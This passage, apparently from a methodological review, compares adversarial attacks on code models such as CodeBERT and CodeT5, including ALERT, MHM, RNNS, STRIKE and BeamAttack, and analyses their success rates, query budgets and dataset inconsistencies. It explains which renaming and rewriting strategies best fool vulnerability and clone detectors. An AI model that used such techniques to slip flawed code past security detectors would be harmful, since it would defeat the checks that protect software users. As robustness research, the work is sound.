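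STRIKE's query count includes only calls to the victim model, but it also depends on which language model writes the rewrites. Duan and colleagues tested two. With OpenChat-3.5, STRIKE made an average of 1,409 calls to its CodeGPT victim for vulnerability detection and succeeded on 98.82% of eligible functions. With GPT-5-nano, it made 332 calls and succeeded on 91.54%. Against CodeBERT, the same change reduced the number of calls only slightly, from 1,505 to 1,465. A query count for STRIKE should therefore be reported with the names of both the rewriting model and the victim.

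### ALERT against CodeBERT, from 53.62% to 0.14%

Five papers report a success rate for ALERT against a CodeBERT victim trained for vulnerability detection:

| Researchers | Data, as labelled | CodeBERT's accuracy | ALERT's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (2022) | Devign, C | 63.76% | 53.62% |
| Tian and colleagues (2023) | Devign, C | 63.76% | 53.62% |
| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | Devign, C | 63.76% | 52.29% |
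| Du and colleagues (2023) | OWASP, Java | 98.70% | 4.23% |
| Duan and colleagues (2026) | Juliet, C | 63.76% | 50.49% |

Devign is the usual name for the labelled functions from FFmpeg and QEMU. Du and colleagues also tested ALERT on the Java version of Juliet, where its success rate was 0.14%.

The first two rows are probably one measurement. Yang and colleagues published six success rates for ALERT, covering CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on three tasks. Tian and colleagues, who report averages of ten runs, give the same six figures to two decimal places. ALERT's genetic algorithm makes random choices, so ten fresh runs would be very unlikely to reproduce all six. Tian and colleagues may have taken the figures from the earlier paper or rerun the code with the same random seed. Either way, the agreement does not independently confirm the result.

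The 52.29% in the RNNS paper is 1.33 points lower than Yang and colleagues' figure, a difference of about 23 functions out of 1,742. One possible reason is Yang and colleagues' rule that a function must have a local variable, which Zhang and colleagues do not mention. If Zhang and colleagues counted functions without one as failures, 43 such functions among the 1,742 would explain the whole gap. Randomness is another possible reason. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the genetic stage added about 70 successes to those of the greedy search, and a different run would not find exactly the same ones.

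Almost every condition changed along with the drop to 4.23%. Du and colleagues used Java instead of C, a benchmark of test cases written to evaluate security scanners, and a far more accurate victim model, which probably leaves a wider margin between the two labels. That margin cannot fully explain the drop, because MHM also renames identifiers and succeeded on more than half of the eligible functions against the same model. ALERT chooses names close to the originals, and these rarely fooled the model.

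A reader who sees only "ALERT, CodeBERT, vulnerability detection" could therefore quote any figure from 0.14% to 53.62% and cite a real experiment.

### The Juliet split that matches Devign

It is unclear from the last row of the table which functions the researchers attacked, and Devign and Juliet are very different collections. Devign contains 27,318 functions from two large open-source projects. Juliet is a suite of small test programs written with known flaws for checking analysis tools, with one version for C and C++ and another for Java.

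CodeXGLUE, a set of shared benchmarks for code models, splits all 27,318 labelled functions in Devign into 21,854 for training, 2,732 for validation and 2,732 for testing. Yang and colleagues reused that split, and Tian and Zhang and their colleagues list the same sizes. Duan and colleagues also list these sizes, but for Juliet C.

CodeBERT's accuracy also matches. All four papers report 63.76%. In a test set of 2,732 functions, each one changes accuracy by about 0.04 points, so the victim model must have classified 1,742 correctly each time. Victims trained separately on different data would rarely match this exactly.

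Other details fit Juliet. Duan and colleagues checked that behaviour had not changed by putting each attacked function back into its complete Juliet source file and running it, which would be hard to do with isolated functions from FFmpeg and QEMU. Their counts of eligible functions for CodeGPT and CodeT5, 1,782 and 1,738, also agree with those models' stated accuracies on 2,732 functions, so that test-set size does not look like a stray entry copied from an older table.

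The match is therefore unexplained, and it does not establish an error. Comparing the experiments' data with the two collections, function by function, would show which collection the functions came from. If they came from Devign, the 50.49% is from another run of ALERT on familiar data, about three points below the original result. If they came from Juliet C, it is a result on new data that is close to the earlier figures by chance.

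The label "Juliet" is misleading, even if correct, because it covers datasets in different languages. ALERT's success rate is 50.49% on data labelled Juliet in one paper and 0.14% in another. The first paper's victim model takes C code and has 64% accuracy, while the second's takes Java and was trained separately. A table comparing such results needs to give at least each dataset's language, version and split along with its name.

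### Victims that share only a name

CodeT5, another pre-trained network, gives a clear view of how much the weights can matter. Zhang and colleagues and Tian and colleagues each fine-tuned it for three tasks with the same split sizes, and both tested ALERT against the results:

| Task | CodeT5's accuracy, Zhang | CodeT5's accuracy, Tian | ALERT's success, Zhang | ALERT's success, Tian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
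| Vulnerability detection | 67.02% | 63.83% | 76.66% | 82.69% |
| Clone detection | 97.84% | 98.08% | 29.20% | 14.29% |
| Authorship attribution | 88.63% | 92.30% | 64.95% | 66.41% |

The two clone-detection victim models are almost equally accurate, but ALERT succeeded twice as often against one as against the other. Each experiment had about 3,900 eligible pairs, so the gap is close to 600 pairs, far more than random choices in the search should produce. The test pairs or the attack's settings might differ in ways that neither group reports, but the simplest explanation is that two training runs produced models with similar accuracy and different weaknesses.

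Zhang and colleagues list the same accuracies as Yang and colleagues for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on vulnerability and clone detection. ALERT's success rates in these four cases are also close, differing by 0.9 to 2.7 points between the two papers. A shared checkpoint (a saved set of weights) would explain both the identical accuracies and the small gaps. Yang and colleagues did make some models available, since Zhang and colleagues attacked three hardened models that came from them. But the accuracies could also match because someone copied them from an earlier table.

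Authorship attribution shows why accuracy is weak evidence of which model a researcher used. Yang and colleagues list accuracies of 90.35% for CodeBERT and 89.48% for GraphCodeBERT on 132 test files. Neither figure is possible with 132 files, because 118, 119 and 120 correct answers give 89.39%, 90.15% and 90.91%. ALERT's original success rates imply 109 eligible files, which fits the 82.57% that Zhang and colleagues list for their CodeBERT rather than the 90.35%.

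The two papers' GraphCodeBERT results imply different counts, 109 and 102. This weakens the case that both groups attacked the same CodeBERT model and that the 90.35% describes something else, though it doesn't rule it out. Publishing a checksum for each set of weights, a short code that changes if the file does, would let readers check directly whether the models were the same.

### What counts as success when the output is text

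For classifiers, all the researchers count an attack as successful when the model's label becomes wrong. Tian and colleagues call their measure the rate of revealed faults, but it is the ordinary success rate, because they count at most one fault per input and divide by the number of inputs the victim classified correctly. They report that CODA reveals 72.51% more faults than ALERT. This is the relative difference between average rates of 72.54% and 42.05%, so the gap is about 30 percentage points. They left generation tasks to future work, so their measure has no rule for scoring generated text.

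The other two papers do have such rules, but they require very different amounts of damage. Duan and colleagues use Du and colleagues' criterion, a BLEU score of 0. Jha and Reddy require the score to drop by a set amount, which they do not report. They score summaries with BLEU and translated or repaired code with CodeBLEU, which also compares the structure and data flow of the two programs.

Both groups attacked a CodeBERT model that summarizes Java functions from CodeSearchNet, a large collection of code and documentation. Their results look directly comparable:

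| Attack | BLEU before | Success criterion | Success rate | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 17.65 | BLEU falls by an unstated amount | 73.70% | 341 |
| STRIKE | 18.75 | BLEU falls to 0 | 89.98% | 155 |

STRIKE's criterion is much harder to meet. In the CodeAttack experiment, the victim's average BLEU fell only from 17.65 to 14.69. If the failed attacks left the score unchanged, each successful one lowered it by about four points on average. The drop was also small on code repair, where CodeAttack's success rate against CodeT5 was 99.36%. The average CodeBLEU fell from 61.13 to 53.21, so the typical repaired function still resembled the reference nearly as much as before.

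Jha and Reddy's CodeAttack also had more access to the victim model, because it uses the model's output probabilities, while Duan and colleagues' STRIKE uses only the finished summary. STRIKE therefore met a stricter test with less information. Even so, the published averages aren't enough to calculate CodeAttack's success rate under STRIKE's rule, which requires the individual summaries.

Outputs that score 0 before the attack would count as successes under a criterion of BLEU 0 and raise the success rate, which is why Duan and colleagues excluded them. Under a rule that requires a drop, they lower the success rate because their score cannot fall further. Jha and Reddy do not say whether they excluded such cases.

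The meaning of a BLEU score of 0 also depends on smoothing. Without smoothing, a summary with no matching four-word sequence scores 0. Many researchers use a smoothed version that gives some credit for shorter matches, so a summary must lose nearly all its overlap to score 0. Duan and colleagues specify BLEU-4 but do not name a smoothing method. The choice affects both how many summaries are eligible and how hard it is for an attack to succeed.

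CodeAttack's edits can change what the program does, which complicates the comparison. It can replace one keyword or operator with another, and in one example it changed `public` to `static` in a C# method. A model that translated the altered method faithfully into Java would also write `static`, so its translation would match the original reference less closely. The lower CodeBLEU could then count as a successful attack even though the model made no mistake. This is more likely when an attack needs only a small drop in CodeBLEU to succeed.

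Neither score distinguishes a slightly wrong answer from a useless one. In an example from Jha and Reddy, the victim model first summarized a Java method as making sure that a fast path emits values in order. After TextFooler's changes, it wrote a fluent sentence about avoiding the need for the fast path to emit a value. After CodeAttack's changes, it wrote "dddddsssss". Neither output shares a four-word sequence with the first summary, so an unsmoothed BLEU against that summary would score both at 0.

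## Studies that re-run several attacks in one setup

Separate papers use different victim weights, test programs and eligible inputs, and a reader cannot remove those differences. Running several attacks on the same trained models and programs avoids them. Du et al., Zhang et al. and Duan et al. each did this in a paper that also introduced a new attack.

| Paper, by the attack it introduced | Attacks compared | Victims | Same for every attack | Different for each attack |
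|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamAttack (2023) | MHM, ACCENT, ALERT, WIR-Random, StyleTransfer | 3 models × 3 tasks | Weights, test programs, success criterion, 30 candidate names at a time | Source of the names, search, stopping rule |
| RNNS (2023) | ALERT, MHM, RNNS | 3 models × 6 tasks | Weights, test programs, success criterion | Candidate pool, search, stopping rule |
| STRIKE (2026) | ALERT, BeamAttack, CODA, ITGen, STRIKE | 3 models × 3 tasks | Weights, test programs, success criterion | Kinds of edit, candidate pool, search, stopping rule, tasks covered |

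Du and colleagues' main comparison has an advantage over the other two because it does not include their own attack. They used its results to design BeamAttack, which they then tested only against ALERT. None of the three groups gave every attack the same number of calls.

### Five attacks on nine victims

Du and colleagues started with twelve published attacks. They excluded those that need the victim model's weights. They also excluded one that inserts fake library calls into whole classes, because their test programs were single functions. Of the eight black-box attacks that remained, they could directly reproduce four: MHM, ACCENT, ALERT and WIR-Random.

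The other four attacks rewrite statements in similar ways. Du and colleagues combined eight common rewrites, such as adding a log statement or swapping two independent statements, into one attack called StyleTransfer. It generates up to 500 variants of a program and tries them on the victim model, apparently without using one result to choose the next variant. Its low success rates are therefore weak evidence about the four published attacks it stands in for, or about structural edits with a better search.

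They chose one victim from each of the three main network designs (CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART) and fine-tuned it for clone detection, vulnerability detection and Java summarization. Each task had 4,000 test inputs. The table gives each attack's averages over the nine fine-tuned victims, then its results against CodeBERT on clone detection. The last column is the average number of model queries (AMQ) divided by the success rate.

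| Attack | Mean success rate | Mean AMQ | Success rate, CodeBERT clones | AMQ, CodeBERT clones | Queries per success, CodeBERT clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 57.83% | 1,614 | 47.13% | 1,884 | 4,000 |
| WIR-Random | 38.77% | 213 | 35.00% | 248 | 710 |
| ACCENT | 36.40% | 160 | 21.58% | 196 | 910 |
| ALERT | 20.32% | 1,946 | 14.48% | 2,264 | 15,600 |
| StyleTransfer | 12.12% | 446 | 0.42% | 498 | 119,000 |

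MHM had the highest success rate against seven of the nine victim models. ACCENT had the highest against the other two, the PLBART models for clone detection and vulnerability detection. ALERT did worse than MHM and WIR-Random against every victim. Du and colleagues attribute this to random names misleading a model more easily than names that fit the context.

Dividing AMQ by the success rate is valid only if AMQ includes failed attacks. StyleTransfer's average of 498 calls under a limit of 500, with hardly any successes, shows that it does. MHM's averages are also consistent with this. If each failed MHM attack used the full 3,000 calls its settings allow, the published figures would imply that successful attacks averaged between about 220 and 1,310 calls across the nine victims, all plausible values.

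The three measures rank the attacks differently. On clone detection with CodeBERT, MHM had the highest success rate, ACCENT the lowest AMQ and WIR-Random the fewest queries per success. Across all nine victims, ACCENT needed the fewest queries per success against six and WIR-Random against the other three. MHM needed 3.6 to 14.6 times as many as the best attack against each victim. Of the four renaming attacks, ALERT needed the most queries per success against every victim.

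### Unequal search limits

Much of the difference in query counts comes from the limits on how long each attack can search. Some of these limits grow with program size and others do not. The last column gives each attack's limit for a function with ten identifiers, calculated here from the published settings.

| Attack | When a failing search ends | Most calls with ten identifiers |
|---|---|---|
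| MHM | After 100 iterations of 30 candidates | About 3,000 |
| ACCENT | After trying 30 candidates for each identifier | About 300 |
| WIR-Random | After ranking the identifiers and trying 30 candidates for each | About 310 |
| ALERT | After a greedy search and then a genetic algorithm, with 5 rounds per identifier and at least 10 in total | About 3,500, plus the ranking |
| StyleTransfer | After 500 variants | 500 |

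MHM and ALERT can therefore make about ten times as many calls on this function as ACCENT and WIR-Random. On a function with three identifiers, ALERT's limit drops to about 1,050 calls plus those used for ranking, while MHM's stays at 3,000. Which attack has the higher limit depends on the length of the test programs.

The attacks also have different kinds of limits. ACCENT and WIR-Random stop after visiting each identifier once, so a higher cap on calls would not change their results. But MHM can rename the same variable again, and it would probably succeed more often with more iterations.

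Du and colleagues tried to make the four renaming attacks comparable by giving each one 30 candidates. The original ACCENT, described in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation*, considered only the five nearest names for each identifier, so it would have made about 50 calls on the ten-identifier function. Du and colleagues also removed its limit on how many identifiers it may replace. Their results are therefore for a stronger version of ACCENT that makes more calls, and they don't show how the original would have ranked.

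Attacks that use the same number of candidate names can still choose them differently. MHM and WIR-Random pick names at random, ACCENT picks names whose vectors are close to the original's, and ALERT uses a language model to generate names that fit the context. A difference in success rate between two of these attacks could come from the names, the search, or the number of calls.

### Three attacks on eighteen victims

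Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 for six classification tasks in C, Java and Python, and ran ALERT and MHM on the resulting 18 models by reusing the source code of both attacks. RNNS, which had the highest success rate against every victim, also had the best averages, calculated here from the published results:

| Attack | Mean success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
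| RNNS | 68.2% | 734 |
| MHM | 52.7% | 790 |
| ALERT | 49.8% | 1,021 |

RNNS made the fewest calls against eight of the 18 victim models, but this count understates its efficiency. It made only 0.21 more calls than MHM on vulnerability detection with CodeT5 and 0.56 more than ALERT on a Python task with CodeBERT, and it succeeded on more programs in both cases. However, it made 1,030 calls against the CodeBERT authorship model, more than either of the other attacks.

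RNNS also had a larger pool of candidate names. Zhang and colleagues describe ALERT's pool as small, MHM's as medium and their own as large. They present the large pool as one of the contributions of RNNS, which is reasonable if the goal is the strongest complete attack. But the comparison doesn't show whether RNNS has a better search algorithm, because the attacks differ in both pool and algorithm.

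In the same paper, the ranking changes with the victim model's weights. Zhang and colleagues ran RNNS and MHM on three CodeBERT models adversarially fine-tuned on examples from ALERT. RNNS still had the higher success rate on vulnerability detection and authorship attribution, but on clone detection MHM reached 28.17% and RNNS 12.90%. On the CodeBERT clone detector without adversarial fine-tuning, RNNS had the higher rate, at 46.50% against 39.66% for MHM.

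They then retrained three CodeBERT models on examples from RNNS, and ran all three attacks on them:

| Retrained victim | RNNS | MHM | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 19.81% | 23.58% | 14.28% |
| Vulnerability detection | 40.46% | 23.69% | 24.53% |
| Java problem classification | 19.67% | 6.65% | 42.91% |

Each attack leads on one task. The victims had been trained on examples generated by RNNS, which puts it at a disadvantage, so this test does not show that RNNS is weaker in general. However, a tester choosing an attack for an adversarially trained model cannot rely on RNNS's lead against all 18 ordinary victims to predict which attack will work best.

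Du and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also got different results for MHM and ALERT, the two attacks their studies share. Du and colleagues found MHM ahead against all nine victims, by an average of 37.5 points. Zhang and colleagues found it ahead against ten of 18, by an average of less than three. Most of the tasks differ, but both groups attacked a CodeBERT clone detector with 4,000 test pairs from the same benchmark. There, MHM led by 33 points in one study and 11 in the other, and it averaged 1,884 calls in one and 972 in the other. Running both attacks on the same victim gives a meaningful comparison for that victim, but the gap can be very different on another group's victim.

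### STRIKE, with its rivals at their default settings

Duan and colleagues ran the official code of the rival attacks ALERT, BeamAttack, CODA and ITGen with the recommended default settings, repeating each experiment three times. The table shows success rates averaged over CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5.

| Attack | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIKE | 35.50% | 98.54% | 73.51% |
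| CODA | 24.55% | 93.32% | Not run: needs class labels |
| ITGen | 20.65% | Not run: released code lacks this task | Not run: released code lacks this task |
| ALERT | 17.85% | 63.10% (recomputed from the three victims) | 48.44% |
| BeamAttack | 14.16% | Not run: released code lacks preprocessing | 37.26% |

Four of the 15 combinations of attack and task are missing, and only STRIKE and ALERT have results for all three tasks. CODA cannot handle summarization because it builds its candidates from programs in another class, and a summary has no class. BeamAttack lacks only the preprocessing code it needs to run on vulnerability detection.

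ITGen's gaps also come from its released code. Huang, Yan and Sun tested ITGen on nine models across classification and generation tasks in *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* (2025), but other researchers could repeat only part of that work with the published code. ITGen's only task in the table is clone detection, the hardest of the three for every attack listed, so averaging each attack over the tasks it ran on would make ITGen look much weaker than ALERT. On clone detection, ITGen did better than ALERT.

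Duan and colleagues tested whether STRIKE's lead could be due to chance. They averaged each input's results over the three runs, then used a paired permutation test, which compares the observed gap between two attacks with the gaps that appear when their results are randomly swapped within each input. They applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when many are run. STRIKE's lead over its strongest rival was significant for all nine combinations of task and victim.

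A paired test suits this design because every attack faces the same programs, and some programs are easier to attack than others. But each victim is a single fine-tuned model, so the test cannot establish whether STRIKE would also lead against a model from another training run. The attacks also stop by their own rules, so a significant lead at default settings could shrink or disappear at an equal number of calls.

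Default settings are fair in that each attack's designers recommended them, but they may put the rivals at a disadvantage on new data. Duan and colleagues varied STRIKE's settings on clone detection with CodeBERT and found that its success rate levelled off around the defaults, while larger values raised the number of calls, sometimes by as much as two to four times. The rivals kept settings that their designers had chosen on other victims, and nobody checked whether their success rates had also levelled off.

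Duan and colleagues counted STRIKE's successes only when the rewritten program passed automatic checks on each kind of edit. They describe no such condition for the other attacks, which puts STRIKE at a disadvantage in the comparison.

For most experiments they plot the number of queries on a relative scale, which is enough to rank the attacks but not to calculate queries per success. On clone detection, ITGen and CODA made fewer queries than STRIKE, and BeamAttack and ALERT made more. On summarization, STRIKE made the fewest. A later experiment with a newer victim model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, gives absolute numbers. STRIKE succeeded on 99.96% of eligible functions with 806 queries on average, and CODA on 96.18% with 1,549, so STRIKE is ahead there on success rate, AMQ and queries per success.

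### BeamAttack and ALERT change places

After the five-attack comparison, which led to BeamAttack, Du and colleagues restricted MHM and WIR-Random to identifiers in one kind of statement at a time and let them replace at most one or three names, with CodeBERT as the victim. With up to three replacements, MHM fooled the summarization model on 88.81% of functions by changing only method names and parameters, but on no more than 35.14% by changing names from any other kind of statement. The most effective names to change were those in `for` loops for clone detection (26.05%) and those in `if` statements for vulnerability detection (21.07%).

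BeamAttack tries identifiers in the order these results suggest. Du and colleagues compared it with ALERT on 18 victims, covering three models, three tasks and two datasets per task. BeamAttack had the higher success rate on all 18 and made fewer calls on 15. It averaged 1,690 calls, against 1,920 for ALERT.

The 18 wins are not all meaningful. On the Java version of Juliet with CodeBERT, BeamAttack's success rate was 0.17% and ALERT's was 0.14%, or about five functions against four. Du and colleagues also seem to have worked out the best order on the same 4,000 inputs per task that they used for half of the comparison, which risks circularity. The other half used three new datasets, and BeamAttack led there too, so circularity cannot fully explain its success.

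But ALERT was ahead of BeamAttack when other researchers ran both attacks. Duan and colleagues found ALERT ahead by 3.7 points on clone detection and 11.2 points on summarization. Huang and colleagues reported that ITGen improved the average success rate by 47.98% over ALERT and 69.70% over BeamAttack. If both figures are relative gains over averages from the same experiments, BeamAttack's average was about 13% below ALERT's.

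No one has explained the reversal. Duan and colleagues used the same benchmarks as Du and colleagues for these two tasks, and both groups' CodeBERT summarization models had a BLEU score of 18.75 before the attack. But Duan and colleagues' third victim model was CodeT5, while Du and colleagues' was PLBART. Duan and colleagues also list a summarization test set of 10,955 functions, from which Du and colleagues drew 4,000 at random. BeamAttack's code may also depend on details of its original setup that the re-run did not reproduce. BeamAttack's advantage over ALERT is therefore uncertain, and a new attack that outperforms only one of them has not necessarily outperformed the stronger one.

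### When the ranking depends on the dataset

A newer comparison shows how much results can depend on the test data alone. In *HogVul*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) attacked CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 models for vulnerability detection, each on three datasets of real C and C++ functions. (They are a different group from Yang and colleagues, who introduced ALERT.) Their attack, HogVul, alternates between renaming and structural changes, using particle swarm optimization, in which a population of altered programs moves towards the best version found so far.

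They compared it with ALERT and with DIP, which leaves names alone and inserts dead code, meaning code that has no effect on the result. They ran each attack ten times on every model. The averages over the three models are calculated here from the published results:

| Dataset | ALERT | DIP | HogVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 79.6% | 54.1% | 92.9% |
| DiverseVul | 50.3% | 67.3% | 86.3% |
| BigVul | 53.4% | 65.3% | 83.4% |
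| All nine victims | 61.1% | 62.2% | 87.5% |

ALERT beat DIP by 25 points on Devign and lost by 17 on DiverseVul, though their averages over all nine victims were about equal. If Yang, He and colleagues had used only Devign, their results would have suggested that renaming works much better than inserting dead code. HogVul beat both attacks on every victim, so its ranking is more secure, although it can both rename and insert dead code.

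Yang, He and colleagues also introduced ASR per query, the attack success rate divided by the number of model queries, to compare attacks with different budgets fairly. HogVul scored highest on this measure for six of the nine victims. If the number of queries is the average per input, ASR per query is the reciprocal of queries per success, so it also favors attacks that skip hard programs. The measure accounts for how many queries each attack used, but it cannot show how one attack would have done with another's budget.

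### Whether more queries go with more success

Du and colleagues conclude that attacks with higher success rates usually need more queries. Zhang and colleagues found no absolute causal relationship between the two. In their RNNS results for 18 victims, CodeT5 on vulnerability detection had the highest success rate, 89.45%, and took the fewest queries. The three victims that took the most queries had success rates of 41.28%, 63.80% and 73.39%.

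Du and colleagues compared attacks with one another, while Zhang and colleagues compared victims under one attack. Attacks succeed more often and stop sooner on fragile victims. In Du and colleagues' data, averaged over the five attacks, the success rate was 52.25% with 366 calls against summarization models and 24.39% with 1,079 calls against clone detectors.

Rank correlation makes the difference easier to see. It runs from 1, when two orderings are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between success rate and AMQ is −0.98 for MHM across Du and colleagues' nine victims, and −0.53 for RNNS across Zhang and colleagues' 18 victims. (All the correlations here are calculated from the published tables.) MHM's correlation is so close to −1 partly because its failed attacks all use about the same number of queries, so every extra success removes a high-query failure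 from the average.

The claim about attacks is weaker than Du and colleagues suggest. Across the average results of their five attacks, the correlation between AMQ and success rate is −0.1. Within individual victims, it is positive for only two of the nine, both summarization models. MHM fits the pattern, with many calls and a high success rate. But ALERT usually made the most calls and had one of the lowest success rates. ACCENT made the fewest calls against all nine victims, yet had a higher success rate than ALERT against seven. WIR-Random had the second-highest mean success rate with the second-lowest mean AMQ.

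Raising the query cap on a single attack can increase both its calls and its successes. This does not mean that an attack with a higher AMQ will beat a different attack, which may have better names or a better search.

Du and colleagues found that attacks on programs with more identifiers tended to make more calls and succeed more often. An average over short and long programs therefore mixes this effect with the differences between attacks and between victim models.

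### MHM and WIR-Random at the same cap

On clone pairs, WIR-Random fooled Du and colleagues' CodeBERT model 35.00% of the time with an average of 248 calls, while MHM succeeded on 47.13% but could use up to 3,000 calls. It is unclear from these figures which attack would succeed more often under a strict cap of 250 calls per pair. WIR-Random's rate would be somewhat lower than 35.00%, because it makes more than 250 calls on functions with many identifiers.

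The published averages only loosely bound MHM's result at 250 calls. Under the same assumption that every failure used 3,000 calls, the 52.87% of attacks that failed would account for 1,586 of the 1,884 calls in the average. The remaining 298 would come from the successful attacks, which would average about 633 calls each.

If more than 86% of the successes had taken 250 calls or fewer, the rest would have needed over 3,000 on average to bring the mean up to 633. MHM's success rate at 250 calls is therefore at most about 41%. It could also be close to zero, if nearly all the successes took slightly more than 250 calls and a few took many more. WIR-Random's 35% is within that range, so the published figures don't show which attack is better at this budget.

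At 3,000 calls, MHM reaches a 47% success rate. WIR-Random would stay near 35% unless the attacker started again with a new random set of names, because it runs out of candidates long before then on most functions. Du and colleagues' experiment therefore supports using MHM when the tester has a large budget, but it does not settle which attack is better for a small one.

If MHM ever trails WIR-Random, only a success-query curve can show the number of calls at which MHM overtakes it. Du and colleagues have released their code and experimental results. If the results include the number of calls for each program, anyone could draw the curves for all five attacks without querying the victim models again.

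## Experiments that hold the candidate pool or the budget fixed

Suppose an older attack succeeds on 30% of programs, and a new one with a different search algorithm and candidate pool succeeds on 50%. Either change alone could explain the gain. To separate their effects, a researcher has to run each search algorithm with each pool, for four experiments instead of two, and give every run the same query limit.

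Different groups have run parts of this design for MHM and ALERT, and the winner depends largely on which names MHM may use.

### MHM with ALERT's names and with its own

All the victims in this table are CodeBERT models.

| Researchers | Names available to MHM | Clones: MHM | Clones: ALERT | Vulnerabilities: MHM | Vulnerabilities: ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (2022) | ALERT's pool | 20.05% | 27.79% | 35.66% | 53.62% |
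| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | Its own fixed vocabulary | 39.66% | 28.67% | 50.51% | 52.29% |
| Du and colleagues (2023) | Random names | 47.13% | 14.48% | 57.12% | 4.23% |

When Yang and colleagues restricted MHM to ALERT's candidate pool, ALERT had a higher success rate against all six victim models. ALERT's greedy stage alone also beat MHM against all six, with far fewer calls. MHM's limit of 100 iterations is unlikely to explain the gap, because it allows about 3,000 calls, far more than the greedy stage needs on most functions. Lowering MHM's limit to match could only reduce its success rate. So for most functions, ALERT's greedy search is the better one in this pool at any cap between the few hundred calls it needs to finish and MHM's 3,000.

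When Zhang and colleagues let MHM use its own candidate names, it overtook ALERT on clone detection. ALERT's success rates in the two papers are close on both tasks, so the victim models and test programs were probably about as hard to attack in both. MHM's success rate rose by 19.6 points on one task and 14.9 on the other. The larger vocabulary is the most likely cause, although a longer search would explain part of the rise if Zhang and colleagues let MHM run for more than 100 iterations.

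These figures also give a rough idea of how much the search and the names each matter. On clone detection, ALERT's search beat MHM's by 7.7 points when both used the same names, but MHM gained 19.6 points from using its own names and overtook ALERT. On vulnerability detection, ALERT's search led by 18.0 points and MHM gained 14.9 from its own names, so ALERT stayed just ahead. With GraphCodeBERT on vulnerability detection, the two effects were again close, but the names mattered slightly more. MHM rose from 55.17% with ALERT's names to 75.19% with its own, just above ALERT's 74.29%.

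The largest change was on authorship attribution, where MHM's success rate against CodeBERT rose from 19.27% to 64.70%. The second figure is doubtful, but even if the true rate was 60.6%, MHM gained more than 41 percentage points.

Du and colleagues found MHM far ahead on both tasks, but their results are harder to interpret because they trained their own victim models and used Java programs for vulnerability detection. WIR-Random is more informative because it combines a ranked search with random names, which makes it a rough substitute for the missing test of ALERT's search with MHM's kind of names. It succeeded on 35.00% of clone pairs and 18.17% of functions in the vulnerability test, against 14.48% and 4.23% for ALERT, even though ALERT also had a genetic algorithm and could make about ten times as many calls. ALERT's low rates in that study are therefore more likely due to its names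 than to its search.

Du and colleagues also held part of the search space fixed by testing one kind of statement at a time. MHM had a higher success rate than WIR-Random in all 36 comparisons, but its lead depended on how many names the attacks could replace. When both attacks could change one method name or parameter in a clone pair, MHM succeeded on 11.01% of pairs and WIR-Random on 1.92%. With three replacements, the rates were 17.90% and 9.91%. WIR-Random probably does worse under the tighter limit because it can only replace the identifier it ranked first, while MHM can try others. The limit on replacements does not limit calls, though, so MHM may also have succeeded more often because it made more attempts.

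### Natural names as a requirement or a handicap

Yang and colleagues treat natural names as part of the task. Altered code has to get past human reviewers to enter a project, and they cite a study in which reviewers at Eclipse and Mozilla rejected 21.7% of patches for bad names or broken coding conventions. They also object that very long names make attacks too easy. CodeBERT splits a long name into many pieces, so one renaming can change a large part of the model's input, and no developer would accept the result.

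In the RNNS experiments on clone detection with CodeBERT, MHM replaced names averaging 6.5 characters with names averaging 10.6, while ALERT replaced names averaging 5.9 characters with names averaging 6.2. Some of MHM's success with its own vocabulary may therefore come from using longer names, which ALERT's candidate pool mostly excludes.

Zhang and colleagues describe ALERT as sacrificing success rate to keep names readable, and argue that a small pool with little variety limits what any search can achieve. Allowing odd names in a robustness test is reasonable, since someone who scans obfuscated code needs to know whether the detector can handle them. Du and colleagues suggest that random names succeed because they produce programs unlike the training data, and models tend to do badly on such programs. This would be a real weakness in the victim model, but we could learn little from it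 about how the model handles code that people normally write.

More experiments would not settle the disagreement, because it is about which mistakes a tester should count. ALERT does better when both attacks use its candidate pool, which is the relevant comparison for a tester who cares only about readable programs. MHM with its own names is the stronger attack on clone detection in both later studies if the tester accepts any valid program. Neither result shows that one search algorithm is better in general.

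### Loosening the limits on one attack

Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on their own attack, RNNS. They removed its limits on how far a new name may differ from the original in meaning and length, and left the search unchanged. These are the results for their six CodeBERT victims:

| Task | Success with limits | Success without | Calls with limits | Calls without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
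| Authorship attribution | 73.39% | 91.74% | 1,030 | 448 |
| Python problem classification | 77.88% | 83.90% | 514 | 461 |
| Java problem classification | 75.12% | 79.70% | 816 | 761 |
| Clone detection | 46.50% | 50.66% | 666 | 956 |
| Vulnerability detection | 69.18% | 72.29% | 588 | 591 |
| C problem classification | 72.96% | 74.70% | 538 | 502 |

The success rate rose against all 18 victims in the full experiment, by an average of 6.8 points (calculated from the published results). The authorship result rose from 80 to 100 successes out of 109 files, a gain of 18.35 points. Zhang and colleagues give the largest gain as 8.35 in their text, probably a typo that dropped the leading 1. The error matters because five of the 18 victims gained more than 8.35 points, so a reader who relied on the text would think the limits mattered much less than they did.

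The number of calls fell against 14 of the 18 victims. (Zhang and colleagues count 15, but their table has four increases.) A looser pool can reduce calls because the attack succeeds sooner when better names are available. On clone detection with CodeBERT, the attack's success rate rose by 4 percentage points, but it made 43% more calls, and its queries per success rose from about 1,430 to 1,890.

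These effects are large compared with the gaps between attacks. With its limits in place, RNNS beat MHM by 8.7 points on authorship attribution with CodeBERT and by 1.1 points on Java problem classification. Removing the limits added 18.4 and 4.6 points to RNNS on the same victims. A researcher could therefore make one attack look much better or worse than another by adjusting a similarity threshold, without changing the search. Here the limits put RNNS at a disadvantage, since MHM had no such restriction on name length.

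### Different searches over the same names

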